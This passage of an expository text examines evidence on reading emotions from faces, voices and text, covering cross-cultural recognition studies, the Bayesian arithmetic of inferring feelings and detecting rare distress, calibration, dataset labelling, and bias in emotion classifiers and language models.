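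| Emotion | Dutch: posed | Dutch: spontaneous | Chinese: posed | Chinese: spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 37% | 17% | 37% | 8% |
| Disgust | 41% | 17% | 44% | 6% |
| Fear | 28% | 16% | 38% | 9% |
| Sadness | 34% | 15% | 52% | 20% |
| Joy | 57% | 32% | 67% | 56% |
| Pride | 26% | 17% | 31% | 15% |
| Compassion | 22% | 20% | 29% | 25% |
| Love | 17% | 16% | 24% | 11% |

A standard correction for guessing, which Gendron and colleagues also use, makes the difference plainer. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of choices, the corrected score is

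(*p* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

Correcting for guessing gives 23 percent for the Dutch and 32 percent for the Chinese on posed expressions, and 7 percent for both on spontaneous ones. The correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly, which is too simple, but 7 percent is very low under any reasonable assumption.

People also recognised negative emotions better than positive ones in posed expressions, but positive emotions better in spontaneous ones. Joy accounts for much of this reversal. Without it, average recognition of spontaneous expressions is only about one percentage point higher for positive emotions than for negative ones among the Dutch, though the gap is still about six points among the Chinese. Companies often want their software to detect anger and fear most of all, and a test on posed faces will make these emotions look much easier to detect than they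 are.

Cong and colleagues' spontaneous clips have their own peculiarities. The people in them were talking about a past emotion, so their mouths were moving for other reasons, and someone telling a sad story may smile politely at the listener. The Dutch people filmed also reported feeling the remembered emotion at an average intensity of only 5.6 out of 10. The correct answer for a posed clip was the emotion the person meant to show, while for a spontaneous clip it was the emotion the person was remembering. Still, reading what people intend to show is a different skill from reading what they feel, and most of the research on universality has tested the first.

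In the third experiment, Dutch and Chinese participants each judged clips from both countries. They correctly identified 33.6 percent of posed expressions from their own culture and 32.0 percent from the other. For spontaneous expressions, the figures were 24.3 and 23.7 percent. Any in-group advantage was tiny, even though Cong and colleagues had kept only clips that people from the expresser's own culture could recognise, which should have increased the advantage. That selection also explains why participants recognised spontaneous expressions more often than in the earlier experiments.

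Ekman had offered his own evidence on spontaneous faces after the anthropologist Margaret Mead objected that his studies showed only that posed expressions were universal. He had American and Japanese observers watch recordings of students from both countries and guess whether each student was watching a stressful film or a dull travelogue. The two groups made nearly the same judgements, whichever country the student came from. But they only had to tell distress from calm, as Ekman acknowledged, and could have succeeded without recognising any particular emotion.

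### The same face in a different situation

Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about the situation when they see a face. Russell's example is a photograph of the basketball player LeBron James, whose face fits the standard description of surprise. The uncropped picture shows him looking up at the hoop, which is unlikely to have surprised him.

In a 1996 experiment by Russell and James Carroll, participants learned that a person was in a situation likely to cause anger and saw the person making the standard fear face. They judged the person to be angry. Russell had expected the face at least to determine whether people judged someone to feel good or bad, but later experiments found that the situation influenced that judgment more than the face did too, and he writes that he was wrong.

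Basic emotion theorists can accept much of this because they agree that context matters, but they have more difficulty with how much it matters. If an expression is an automatic signal of a particular emotion, observers should trust it over the situation, because different people react differently to the same event. In these experiments, observers trusted the situation over the expression. Asking only observers can't show whether this made them more accurate.

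Cultures may also differ in how much context people use when they read a face. In a study described in Penn State's chapter, Takahiko Masuda and colleagues showed American and Japanese participants cartoons of a central figure surrounded by other people. The Japanese thought a sad figure looked less sad when the surrounding people didn't look sad, while the Americans gave about the same rating either way. In a follow-up with eye-tracking, both groups looked at the central figure for the first second, but by the next second the Japanese had begun to look at the others.

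A program that crops each face out of a video before classifying it discards information that human observers rely on heavily. An assistant that reads a curt message without the preceding conversation is similarly limited. Adding context won't necessarily make a program agree with everyone, because people weigh context differently.

### What "universal" can mean

By the mid-1990s, the two sides agreed on more than the tone of their exchanges suggested. Russell's *Facial expressions of emotion* reports agreement on at least "Minimal Universality", the idea that people everywhere can infer something from faces. Russell put the amount of universality above 0 percent and below 100. Ekman disliked the idea of a single amount because he thought some aspects of expression were universal and others were not.

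Calling an expression universal could mean that people in every society match it to the expected emotion more often than they would by guessing, that most people in every society do so, or, much more strongly, that it means the same thing everywhere. Researchers have often collected evidence for the weakest claim and let readers assume the strongest.

The weak claim has the best support, especially for posed faces and short lists of answers. Even there, it is safer to say that people everywhere can tell pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones than that they can identify six emotions. When the Hadza chose their own words, they did better than chance on only two of the six faces, the scowl and the smile. Better-than-chance results also don't explain why people agree. Russell illustrates this with Aristotle's physics, which correctly predicts that earth will settle below water and air in a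 beaker, even though its account of the elements is wrong.

The claim that most people agree is well supported in a narrower range of cases. In the literate countries that Ekman reviewed, a majority chose the expected word in 120 of 126 combinations of country and emotion. Most Fore adults also chose the expected face in his story task, except when they had to distinguish fear from surprise. But the claim fails for most faces when Hadza participants supplied their own words, and for all the spontaneous expressions that Dutch and Chinese people saw from their compatriots, except joy among the Chinese.

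This research doesn't support the claim that expressions mean the same thing everywhere. Agreement rates differ too much between societies, and the Trobriand reading of the gasp suggests that even the meaning can differ. Microsoft's former page for its emotion-detection product implied that expressions are universal. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people in many countries usually choose the same word for a posed face when given a short list.

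## The arithmetic of inferring a feeling from a sign

A security agent sees a traveller scowl and concludes that he is angry. Barrett and colleagues call this a reverse inference, because it goes from a visible sign back to the state that may have produced it. The agent needs to know p(anger | scowl), the probability that a scowling person is angry. Production studies mostly measure p(scowl | anger), how often angry people scowl.

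The probability that an angry person is scowling, p(scowl | anger), is easy to confuse with the probability that a scowling person is angry, p(anger | scowl), but they can be very different. Most professional basketball players are tall, but hardly any tall people are professional basketball players. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two probabilities. Statisticians call p(anger | scowl) the positive predictive value of a scowl, but the accepted manuscript of Barrett and colleagues' review defines that term as "the probability that someone who is angry is scowling", which is p(scowl | anger).

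### Four criteria for a reverse inference

Barrett and colleagues think a facial movement should meet four criteria before anyone treats it as the expression of an emotion: reliability, specificity, generalisability and validity. Reliability is how often people make the movement when they feel the emotion, and they count rates of 70 to 90 percent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak. But a man who scowls all day will scowl every time he is angry, and nobody can infer his mood from that. A scowl must also be specific to anger, and not a common sign of sadness, confusion or indigestion.

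Generalisability requires the same pattern in other studies and other populations, including infants, people born blind and people in small-scale societies. Validity requires evidence that the person is in the expected state, preferably evidence that doesn't depend on subjective reports. Barrett and colleagues say that researchers almost never address validity. Most production studies don't report specificity either, so anyone who calculates p(anger | scowl) has to assume at least one of the numbers in the calculation.

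### Bayes' rule and the scowling traveller

There are two ways to work out what share of a crowd is both angry and scowling. One is to multiply the share who are angry by the share of angry people who scowl. The other is to multiply the share who scowl by the share of scowling people who are angry. Both must give the same answer:

p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) = p(anger | scowl) × p(scowl)

Dividing both sides by p(scowl) gives Bayes' rule, which constructionists also use to describe how a brain interprets a racing heart:

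p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / p(scowl)

Here p(anger) is the base rate, or how common anger is in the setting before anyone looks at a face. The last term, p(scowl), covers everyone who scowls, angry or not:

p(scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) + p(scowl | no anger) × p(no anger)

Suppose 5 percent of the people in an airport queue are angry, and 30 percent of angry people scowl, as do 10 percent of everyone else. The 30 percent is generous, since Durán and Fernández-Dols found the complete predicted expression in an average of 13 percent of emotional episodes. In a queue of 1,000 people, 50 are angry and 15 of those scowl. Another 95 people scowl without being angry. The agent therefore sees 110 scowling people, of whom only about 14 percent are angry. It learns even less from a face without a scowl, which lowers the probability of anger only from 5 percent to about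 4 percent.

Now suppose the agent works at a complaints desk where half the customers are angry, and angry and non-angry people scowl at the same rates as before. Of 1,000 customers, 150 are angry and scowling, and 50 are scowling but not angry, so 75 percent of the scowling customers are angry.

The reason is easier to see in odds, the probability that someone is angry divided by the probability that they aren't:

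odds after seeing the scowl = odds before × p(scowl | anger) / p(scowl | no anger)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio, and for this scowl it is .30 / .10 = 3. The scowl changes the odds of anger from 1:19 to 3:19 in the queue, and from 1:1 to 3:1 at the complaints desk. The agent would learn more from knowing where a person is standing than from seeing their face, because being at the desk rather than in the queue multiplies the odds by 19, while the scowl multiplies them by only 3.

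### Combining the face with the situation

According to the *Supplemental Material* (2019) to Barrett and colleagues' review, contextual cues dominate what people infer from a face in most studies. If faces are as weak a sign as the production studies suggest, relying on context is sensible, at least where people know the setting well.

Researchers have turned the habit into a method called Bayesian cue integration. *Knowledge-based Emotion Recognition using Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each decide whether to cooperate. Some observers judge a player's face without knowing the outcome, and others judge the outcome without seeing the face. The method combines the two sets of judgements to predict what observers with both kinds of information will say. If the face and the situation provide independent evidence about an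 emotion *e*, then

p(*e* | face, situation) is proportional to p(*e* | face) × p(*e* | situation) / p(*e*)

For example, suppose a face looks equally likely to be happy or sad, the situation suggests sadness with probability .9, and the two emotions are equally common overall. The combined probability of sadness is still .9, because the ambiguous face adds no information. In *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025), Han and colleagues replaced the human judgements with face-reading software and a language model, and still predicted observers' judgements quite accurately.

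The formula works across situations only if a scowl is equally good evidence of anger in each, and sometimes it won't be. In an exam hall, perhaps 30 percent of angry students scowl, but 40 percent of the others scowl in concentration. With a base rate of 5 percent, a scowl would lower the probability of anger to just under 4 percent. A company that measured scowling rates at a complaints desk can't assume they hold in a classroom, which is why Barrett and colleagues include generalisability among their criteria.

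### A detector for rare distress

The same arithmetic applies to typed messages, and it matters most when the state is rare. Suppose a program that looks for signs of suicidality flags 90 percent of suicidal users (its sensitivity, also called reliability) and leaves 99 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of the chatbot's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. At that base rate, a million weekly users would include 1,500 such people. The program would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also flag 1 percent of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people, so only about 12 percent of its alarms would be right.

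Some of OpenAI's other estimates are lower, and the same program would do worse on those:

| Indicator, as OpenAI estimated it | How common | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent, weekly users | 0.15% | 12% |
| Psychosis or mania, weekly users | 0.07% | 6% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent, messages | 0.05% | 4% |
| Psychosis or mania, messages | 0.01% | 0.9% |

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. When a disease is that rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

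OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gives no new estimate of how many show signs of distress. If the share is still 0.15 percent, about 1.35 million people show such signs each week. The program would miss 135,000 of them and raise about nine million false alarms.

However, the 0.15 percent counts users whose conversations contain certain indicators. It isn't a count of suicidal people, since someone can plan suicide without typing a word about it. A program with 99 percent specificity would flag 1 percent of users even if none of them were suicidal. If 0.15 percent is simply the share that OpenAI's system flags, its false alarm rate must be far lower than the 1 percent assumed here. The announcement doesn't give error rates for the detection. At this base rate, a program with 90 percent sensitivity would need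 a specificity of about 99.87 percent for half its alarms to be right.

### Calibration

A program that reports a probability should also be right about how often it is right. It is well calibrated if, among all the cases where it reports 80 percent confidence, it turns out to be correct 80 percent of the time. These invented results come from a program that is not:

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Correct | Hit rate |
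|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 220 | 55% |
| 75% | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| 95% | 200 | 140 | 70% |

The program's 55 percent figure is accurate, but when it reports 95 percent, it is right only 70 percent of the time, so it misleads people most when its reported confidence is highest. A developer could use this table to make the program report 70 percent in those cases.

A well-calibrated program isn't necessarily useful. If 5 percent of the people in the airport queue are angry, a program that reports a 5 percent chance of anger for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the agent distinguish the angry people from the rest.

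Calibration can also fail when a product moves to a new setting. A program developed at the complaints desk could correctly report a 75 percent chance of anger for every scowl. In the airport queue, it would still report 75 percent for the same scowls, but only 14 percent of the people scowling would be angry. A developer who knew the new base rate could correct the odds, but few are likely to know what share of people in a given queue are angry.

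*Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) tested a correction of this kind on six open-source language models. Each scene could have any of the 256 possible combinations of eight emotion labels. The paper combined each model's confidence in the separate labels with information about how common the labels were and which ones occurred together. The correction helped most with models that had predicted rare emotions too often. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.1 points on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Llama-3.1-8B, whose predictions already matched how common the emotions were, went from 47.15 to 47.16. These gains are probably a best case, because the paper took the base rates from the full set of labels and chose the weight that gave each model its highest score.

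### What a single label leaves out

Many emotion classifiers return one label from a fixed list. Suppose a well-calibrated model processes the message "fine, whatever, just fix it" and assigns a 70 percent probability to the user feeling no particular emotion, 12 percent to anger, 6 percent to sadness, and 3 percent each to fear, disgust, surprise and happiness. If the developer removes the no-emotion option and rescales the other six probabilities to total 100 percent, anger rises from 12 to 40 percent. If the software then passes on only the most likely label, the assistant receives "anger" without the original 12 percent estimate.

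Participants in forced-choice experiments face the same restriction when they can't answer "none of these". Barrett and colleagues note that in most studies that let people rate faces on a continuous scale, people don't treat an emotion as simply present or absent. A developer can avoid the problem by including "no particular emotion" and "something else" among the options and passing on the probability of every option.

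### How sure a system should be before it acts

An assistant doesn't always need to be confident to respond well. How confident it should be depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the person is in the state, *F* the cost of acting when they aren't, and *M* the cost of failing to act when they are. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when

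*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The costs below are assumptions, and reasonable people would choose different ones. They illustrate the consequences of an alarm that is right 12 percent of the time.

| Possible action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above | Act at 12%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 1 | 99 | 1% | Yes |
| Ask whether the person is safe | 1 | 19 | 5% | Yes |
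| Alert a relative | 1 | 1 | 50% | No |

A miss does less harm in the last row because the only harm counted is what alerting a relative would have prevented beyond the gentler steps. A false alarm may also do more harm there, since it can reveal something private or damage a relationship. The formula works only if *p* is well calibrated. A program that estimated 60 percent when the true figure was 12 percent would alert relatives when it should not.

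OpenAI sets different thresholds for different actions. Its help page *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe* explains that the company would rather flag too much than too little in the moderation warnings developers see when they generate text. A mistaken warning there is a small nuisance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can notify a friend or relative the user has chosen. Trained reviewers check every case before a notification goes out, and the company concedes that a notification may still not reflect exactly what the person is experiencing.

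A second check can help a great deal. If reviewers also had 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, and their errors were independent of the program's, about 92 percent of the cases that both flagged would be genuine. Their errors won't be fully independent, because a dark joke that fools the program may also fool a reviewer who reads the same words. Review also takes time, and with 900 million users, the assumed program would send reviewers about ten million cases a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the messages it has to read. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports missed cases.

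### What the probability refers to

Both theories accept Bayes' rule, but they disagree about what "anger" means in p(anger | scowl). For a basic emotion theorist, anger is a hidden state that produces signs, much as a disease produces symptoms. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) sets out a model with this structure, based on work by Ong and colleagues, in which emotions cause expressions and actions. To infer the emotion, observers can combine these signs with what happened and what the person wanted. They can also use the emotion to infer what the person wanted or expected. For example, someone who seems surprised and happy to receive a gift probably wanted it and didn't expect it. Ong and colleagues meant this as an account of how ordinary people reason about emotions, so it doesn't show that emotions work this way.

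For a constructionist, the quantity is the probability that the person's own brain has categorised the moment as anger. The calculation is the same, but the 30 percent is harder to defend as a general figure, because it would be an average over many situations and might not hold in any of them. A constructionist would therefore want separate rates for each setting and ideally for each person. A basic emotion theorist would expect angry people to scowl more than others in most settings, and would treat the exam hall as an exception.

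The two theorists would disagree about how much weight to give a sincere denial from the traveller, as they would with the husband who spoke through clenched teeth. Their disagreement matters less for the distress detector, because whether someone is planning suicide doesn't depend on which emotion that person or anyone else would name.

In practice, many systems estimate neither quantity. *Knowledge-based Emotion Recognition using Large Language Models* states that Bayesian cue integration predicts what observers believe someone feels, not what the person feels. It cites earlier research suggesting that observers agree better with people's own reports when they know the context, so context may bring observers' beliefs closer to what people feel. But a program that is perfectly calibrated to observers' opinions can still be badly wrong about the people they observed.

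## How machines are trained to label feelings, and whom they misread

Programs that recognise emotions mostly learn from observers' opinions about what people feel. Suppose a company wants software that can label messages such as "fine, whatever, just fix it". Its developers collect thousands of messages, choose a list of permitted labels and pay several people to apply them. They train a program to reproduce those labels and test it on messages they kept out of training. If the annotators labelled a test message "annoyed" and the program does too, its score goes up, even if the sender felt something else.

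Developers follow the same steps for photographs and recordings. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) describes AffectNet, a popular collection of faces gathered by searching the web. Annotators labelled about 300,000 of the images by hand. For voice, *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) uses MSP-Podcast, which contains 237 hours of unacted speech. GoEmotions, a widely used text dataset, consists of English Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five readers. *BRIGHTER* (2025) extends the method to 28 languages, most of which earlier research had neglected.

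| Dataset | Samples | Possible labels | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | About 300,000 photographs of faces | Neutral, happy, sad, surprise, fear, anger, disgust, contempt | People looking at the photograph |
| MSP-Podcast | 151,654 segments of speech | Ratings of valence and arousal | Listeners |
| GoEmotions | 58,011 comments | 27 emotions and neutral | Readers |
| BRIGHTER | Texts in 28 languages | One or more emotions per text | Fluent readers |

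The way developers collect samples affects what the programs learn. Khan and Stinson examined 761 images from AffectNet and a similar dataset, RAF-DB, and judged 41 percent of them to be posed. They counted an image as posed if, for example, it showed a recognisable actor in a scene, a model against a plain background or a smile without raised cheeks. The figure is rough, since people can also raise their cheeks on purpose. Cong and colleagues found that posed expressions are easier to recognise than spontaneous ones, so a program's score on these photographs probably overstates how well it reads spontaneous expressions.

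### What the label list leaves out

Basic emotion theory shapes the labels developers choose. AffectNet's list consists of Ekman's six emotions, contempt and "neutral". *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark for language models that accept images, still makes the model choose among the same eight labels. Like the forced-choice experiments on human observers, it offers no "something else" option.

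Other theories suggest other labels. GoEmotions, which Alan Cowen helped create, has 27 emotions, the same number he and Keltner had counted in people's reactions to video clips. MSP-Podcast's listeners rated how pleasant and how activated each speaker sounded. These ratings don't require listeners to choose a category, but constructionists would probably object to two ratings as much as to a fixed list of emotion words.

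Accuracy also depends on how many labels a model can choose from. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 405B short scenarios, each illustrating one of 135 emotion words. The model named the intended word 15.2 percent of the time. When the researchers sorted the words into six families and accepted any word from the right family, accuracy rose to 87.1 percent. Anyone comparing two products' accuracy should therefore check how many labels each chose from.

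A program with a short list of labels may not have one for what a person feels. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), 20 people each had two conversations with a voice assistant and reported how they felt. In 17 of the 40 conversations they reported calmness or attention, but the face-reading program's six labels included neither. It classified five of the eight attentive users as disgusted, presumably because people look serious when they concentrate. When users reported feelings it did have labels for, it matched their reports only 23.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. A language model that analysed the users' words had more labels and matched 45 percent of the reports. The longer list didn't solve the problem, though, because the model identified only one of the eight attentive users, compared with 12 of the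 14 happy ones.

### When people label their own feelings

Emotion datasets rarely include people's own accounts of what they felt. To find out how much this matters, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to submit their own posts, 729 in total, and mark every emotion each one expressed, using the GoEmotions list. Five language models from 2024 then labelled each post, as did three annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three who differed from the writer in at least two of these.

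Li and colleagues scored the annotators with F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of an annotator's labels that the author had also chosen, with recall (*R*), the share of the author's labels that the annotator found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Averaged over the emotions, annotators who resembled the author scored .32 out of a possible 1, those who didn't scored .28, and the language models scored .40. The models found more of the authors' emotions than the similar annotators did (recall of .50 against .29), but were right no more often when they named one (precision of .38 for both). Telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely helped.

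Agreement was high when authors used explicit words such as "happy" or "thank you". It was much lower for posts such as one that introduced a pet dove called Toki with a smiley. Its author had labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors also chose "neutral" for posts that looked emotional to everyone else.

These scores probably exaggerate how badly strangers misread people. With 27 emotions to choose from, an annotator who picks "joy" when a post's author picked "excitement" gets no credit. Authors might also have chosen differently on another day, and Li and colleagues didn't measure how consistently authors label their own posts. On the other hand, the authors reported what each post expressed, and asking what they had felt might have widened the gap.

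Newer models do better when they have more information. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in the United States and Britain, who wrote them in response to an AI chatbot's questions and labelled their own emotions. Five strangers labelled each of 500 of these accounts. The table gives F1 scores for the strangers and two recent models, measured against the writers' own labels.

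| | Positive emotions, averaged by story | Positive emotions, all labels pooled | Negative emotions, averaged by story | Negative emotions, all labels pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | .615 | .525 | .564 | .543 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .490 | .535 | .639 | .621 |
| GPT-5.2 | .556 | .517 | .630 | .614 |

Sun and colleagues scored the models in two ways, by averaging the stories' scores and by pooling all the labels. The models beat the average observer on negative emotions with both methods. On positive emotions, they were clearly worse with averaging but about equal with pooling, so this weakness may be smaller than it first appears. The models often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration.

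Sun and colleagues also asked the writers to explain their appraisals, such as who was responsible and how much control they had. The models predicted the writers' appraisal ratings better when given these explanations. But when the models wrote their own explanations before naming the emotions, they tended to exaggerate the emotion, and their scores for negative emotions fell by .10 for GPT-5.2 and .055 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Prompting an assistant to reason at length about a user's feelings could therefore make its guess worse. An assistant also usually has less information than the models had here, since the stories averaged about 95 words and described a whole event.

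*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) comes closer to the spreadsheet user's situation. In the study, 179 Flemish participants each played a customer in 12 typed conversations. They were told they were talking to a chatbot, but a student wrote the replies. Afterwards they labelled their own messages from the first conversation. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Three outside annotators reached .61 with one another, but only .21 with the participants.

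The annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other about gratitude, probably because "thank you" is easy to spot. Yet in 56 percent of the cases where anyone chose gratitude, only the annotator did, presumably because many participants typed "thank you" out of politeness. But in more than 70 percent of the cases involving fear or relief, only the participant reported the emotion. Some participants who said they were annoyed had written messages that annotators considered neutral.

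Part of this gap may come from the method. The participants were acting out invented problems, and they labelled the first conversation only after finishing the other eleven, which took about an hour and a half in all. They also had no training in using the labels.

### The same gap in voices

El-Tawil and colleagues trained programs on MSP-Podcast and tested them on recordings of people who had talked for about two minutes and then rated their own valence and arousal. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The best program's correlation with listeners' ratings of arousal was .48, but its correlation with the speakers' own ratings was .03. The programs predicted valence better, and most had a correlation of about .3 with the speakers' ratings.

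Better software alone wouldn't have closed this gap, because the human listeners' ratings of arousal didn't agree with the speakers' own ratings either. A program that copied the listeners perfectly would also have failed to match the speakers' ratings. For valence, the listeners' agreement with the speakers was about .3, similar to the programs'.

In a second dataset, IEMOCAP, listeners and speakers agreed much more closely, at .56 for arousal and .78 for valence. Those speakers were acting, and they rated themselves while rewatching their recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing explains much of the difference. People who watch recordings of themselves become partly onlookers, so developers who collect self-reports this way may get labels that look more predictable but are less informative about what the speakers felt at the time.

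The programs did much better when people talked about something that mattered to them. A language model rated how personally significant each recording was. The correlation between its predictions of valence and the speakers' own reports reached .8 for the most significant recordings but was near zero for the least significant. El-Tawil and colleagues checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand, so the exact figures need confirmation. If the pattern holds, an assistant would have better grounds for judging people's feelings when they discuss something important to them, such as a divorce, than when they discuss a routine task.

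### When annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree with one another as well as with the writer. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6 percent of GoEmotions comments, and that no two shared a label for 6.3 percent. Developers usually take a majority vote, so a three-to-two split produces the same training label as a unanimous decision.

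They can instead keep the shares. Suppose three of five annotators think "fine, whatever, just fix it" sounds annoyed and two think it sounds neutral. The training target is then .6 for annoyance and .4 for neutral, and a program that is certain of annoyance loses points for its certainty. Developers can compare the annotators' shares, *p*, with the program's, *q*, by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

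JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p* / *m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q* / *m*)

Here *m* is the average of *p* and *q* for each label, and the sums run over all the labels. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. For the program that gives annoyance a probability of 1, *m* is .8 for annoyance and .2 for neutral, and the divergence is about .24. The same program would be entirely correct if it were scored against the majority vote.

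Inoshita and colleagues asked four language models to label 2,000 GoEmotions comments, 40 times each, and treated the spread of each model's answers as its distribution over the labels. The average divergence from the human annotators was .56 for GPT-5.4-mini and .59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, scored .30 after training on GoEmotions. Both newer models chose disapproval and annoyance too often and "neutral" too rarely, a bias that could lead an assistant to misread brisk messages as disapproving or annoyed.

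The models were also poor at predicting which comments people would disagree about. The spread of a model's answers correlated with the spread of the annotators' answers at .20 to .24, compared with .47 for RoBERTa. Adjusting the models' outputs afterwards reduced the divergence by at most 14 percent.

Inoshita and colleagues made the test harder than ordinary use in one respect by deliberately including many comments on which annotators disagreed completely. Three to five annotators also give only a crude estimate of how opinion divides. But asking models to imitate different kinds of people isn't a promising substitute for more annotators. When Sun and colleagues gave open-source models the demographic details and personality scores of real annotators, this had an inconsistent effect on how well the models matched human disagreement.

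Keeping the distribution is a clear improvement over a majority vote, but it is still a distribution of onlookers' opinions.

### Dialect and race

If annotators misunderstand a group of people, a program trained on their labels will probably repeat the mistake. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested this with 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them rich in features of African American Vernacular English. This dialect has its own grammar. For example, "they be" describes something people do habitually. Three African American speakers of the dialect supplied the reference labels for those tweets.

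SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly labeled as angry 25 percent of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60 percent of those in the African American dialect. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often for the African American dialect as for general American English. It also missed joy four times as often. Swearing seems to explain part of the difference, because it influenced the programs and the annotators from outside the community more than it influenced the African American annotators.

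Dorn and colleagues counted SpanEmo as detecting an emotion whenever its score reached .05. This very low threshold probably inflated both of its error rates, but it doesn't explain why they differ so much, and GPT-4o-mini showed a similar disparity without a threshold. A more serious limitation is that nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets, which date from 2010 to 2014, what they felt. The study shows that the programs' labels differ from those of people who know the dialect, who are likely to be better judges than outsiders but can also be wrong.

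Researchers had found a similar pattern in face-reading software years earlier. In a 2018 test that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) lists among its AI incidents, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API analysed photographs of professional basketball players. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones, and Face++ rated Black players as angrier even after accounting for their smiles.

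Khan and Stinson tested two newer face classifiers on photographs of people from seven observed racial groups. Among faces the programs labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, the share that were smiling was 23.4 percent for white people, 33 percent for Black people, 35.6 percent for East Asian people and 37.7 percent for Southeast Asian people.

These percentages don't show how often a smiling face gets a negative label, so they aren't error rates. If the photographs of Southeast Asian people contained more smiles, even an unbiased program could produce a higher share. The results are a good reason to suspect bias, but they don't measure its size. They also come from specialised face classifiers, and general-purpose models that accept images could behave differently.

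### Language and culture

A program's errors can also change with the language. For *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 test items in both Chinese and English and gave them to nine models. GPT-5 identified emotions that a character was hiding 57.6 percent of the time in Chinese and 31.9 percent in English. All nine models did worse on this task in English, including those from American companies.

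We can't yet conclude that these models understand Chinese speakers better, because the researchers work in Shanghai and Beijing, and the answers they marked correct may reflect Chinese expectations about how people hide their feelings. In one item, a senior colleague calls a proposal immature without saying why, and the man who wrote it replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that he felt aggrieved, but the answer marked correct was aversion or dissatisfaction. Because he is fictional, the correct answer depends entirely on the judgment of the person who wrote the test.

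Facial expressions can also differ greatly between countries, as Cowen and colleagues showed in their webcam study of American and Japanese viewers. BRIGHTER likewise reports that performance on text varied widely between languages, so a product's average score may be little help to someone who wants to use it in only one language.

### Age, autism and disability

Children and autistic people may be especially hard for these programs to read, because the training images include few children and autistic people's expressions can differ from those most annotators expect. In *The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism*, Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues (2020) tested the face classifiers that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Sighthound sold at the time. The test set was 2,602 video frames of 21 autistic children, aged about seven on average, acting out emotions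 in a guessing game.

No classifier labelled more than 60.2 percent of the frames correctly. A program that labelled every frame neutral would have scored 53.5 percent, because 1,393 of the frames were neutral. No classifier recognised more than about one in nine angry frames or one in seven disgusted ones, but there were only 51 angry frames. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the children's autism, their age or the playacting caused the errors.

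The reference labels may also be wrong. Kalantarian and colleagues had two adults label the frames and kept only those on which both adults agreed. *Mismatching Expressions* compared autistic and non-autistic people's faces and found differences in the arrangement and movement of facial features. These differences varied with the emotion and the part of the face, so developers couldn't correct for them with a single adjustment. They may help explain why autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty reading each other. If non-autistic annotators misread an autistic child, a program that repeats their mistake will be scored as correct.

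There is some evidence that data on older people are skewed, but less evidence about whether programs misread their feelings. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) analysed a very large collection of web images and found that people under 30 were underrepresented among faces labelled angry or disgusted. Men were overrepresented in the same two categories, and women among faces labelled happy. A program trained on such images could become more likely to label older men as angry. But with so many images, software must have assigned the emotion labels, so the skew could come from the photographs or from the labelling software.

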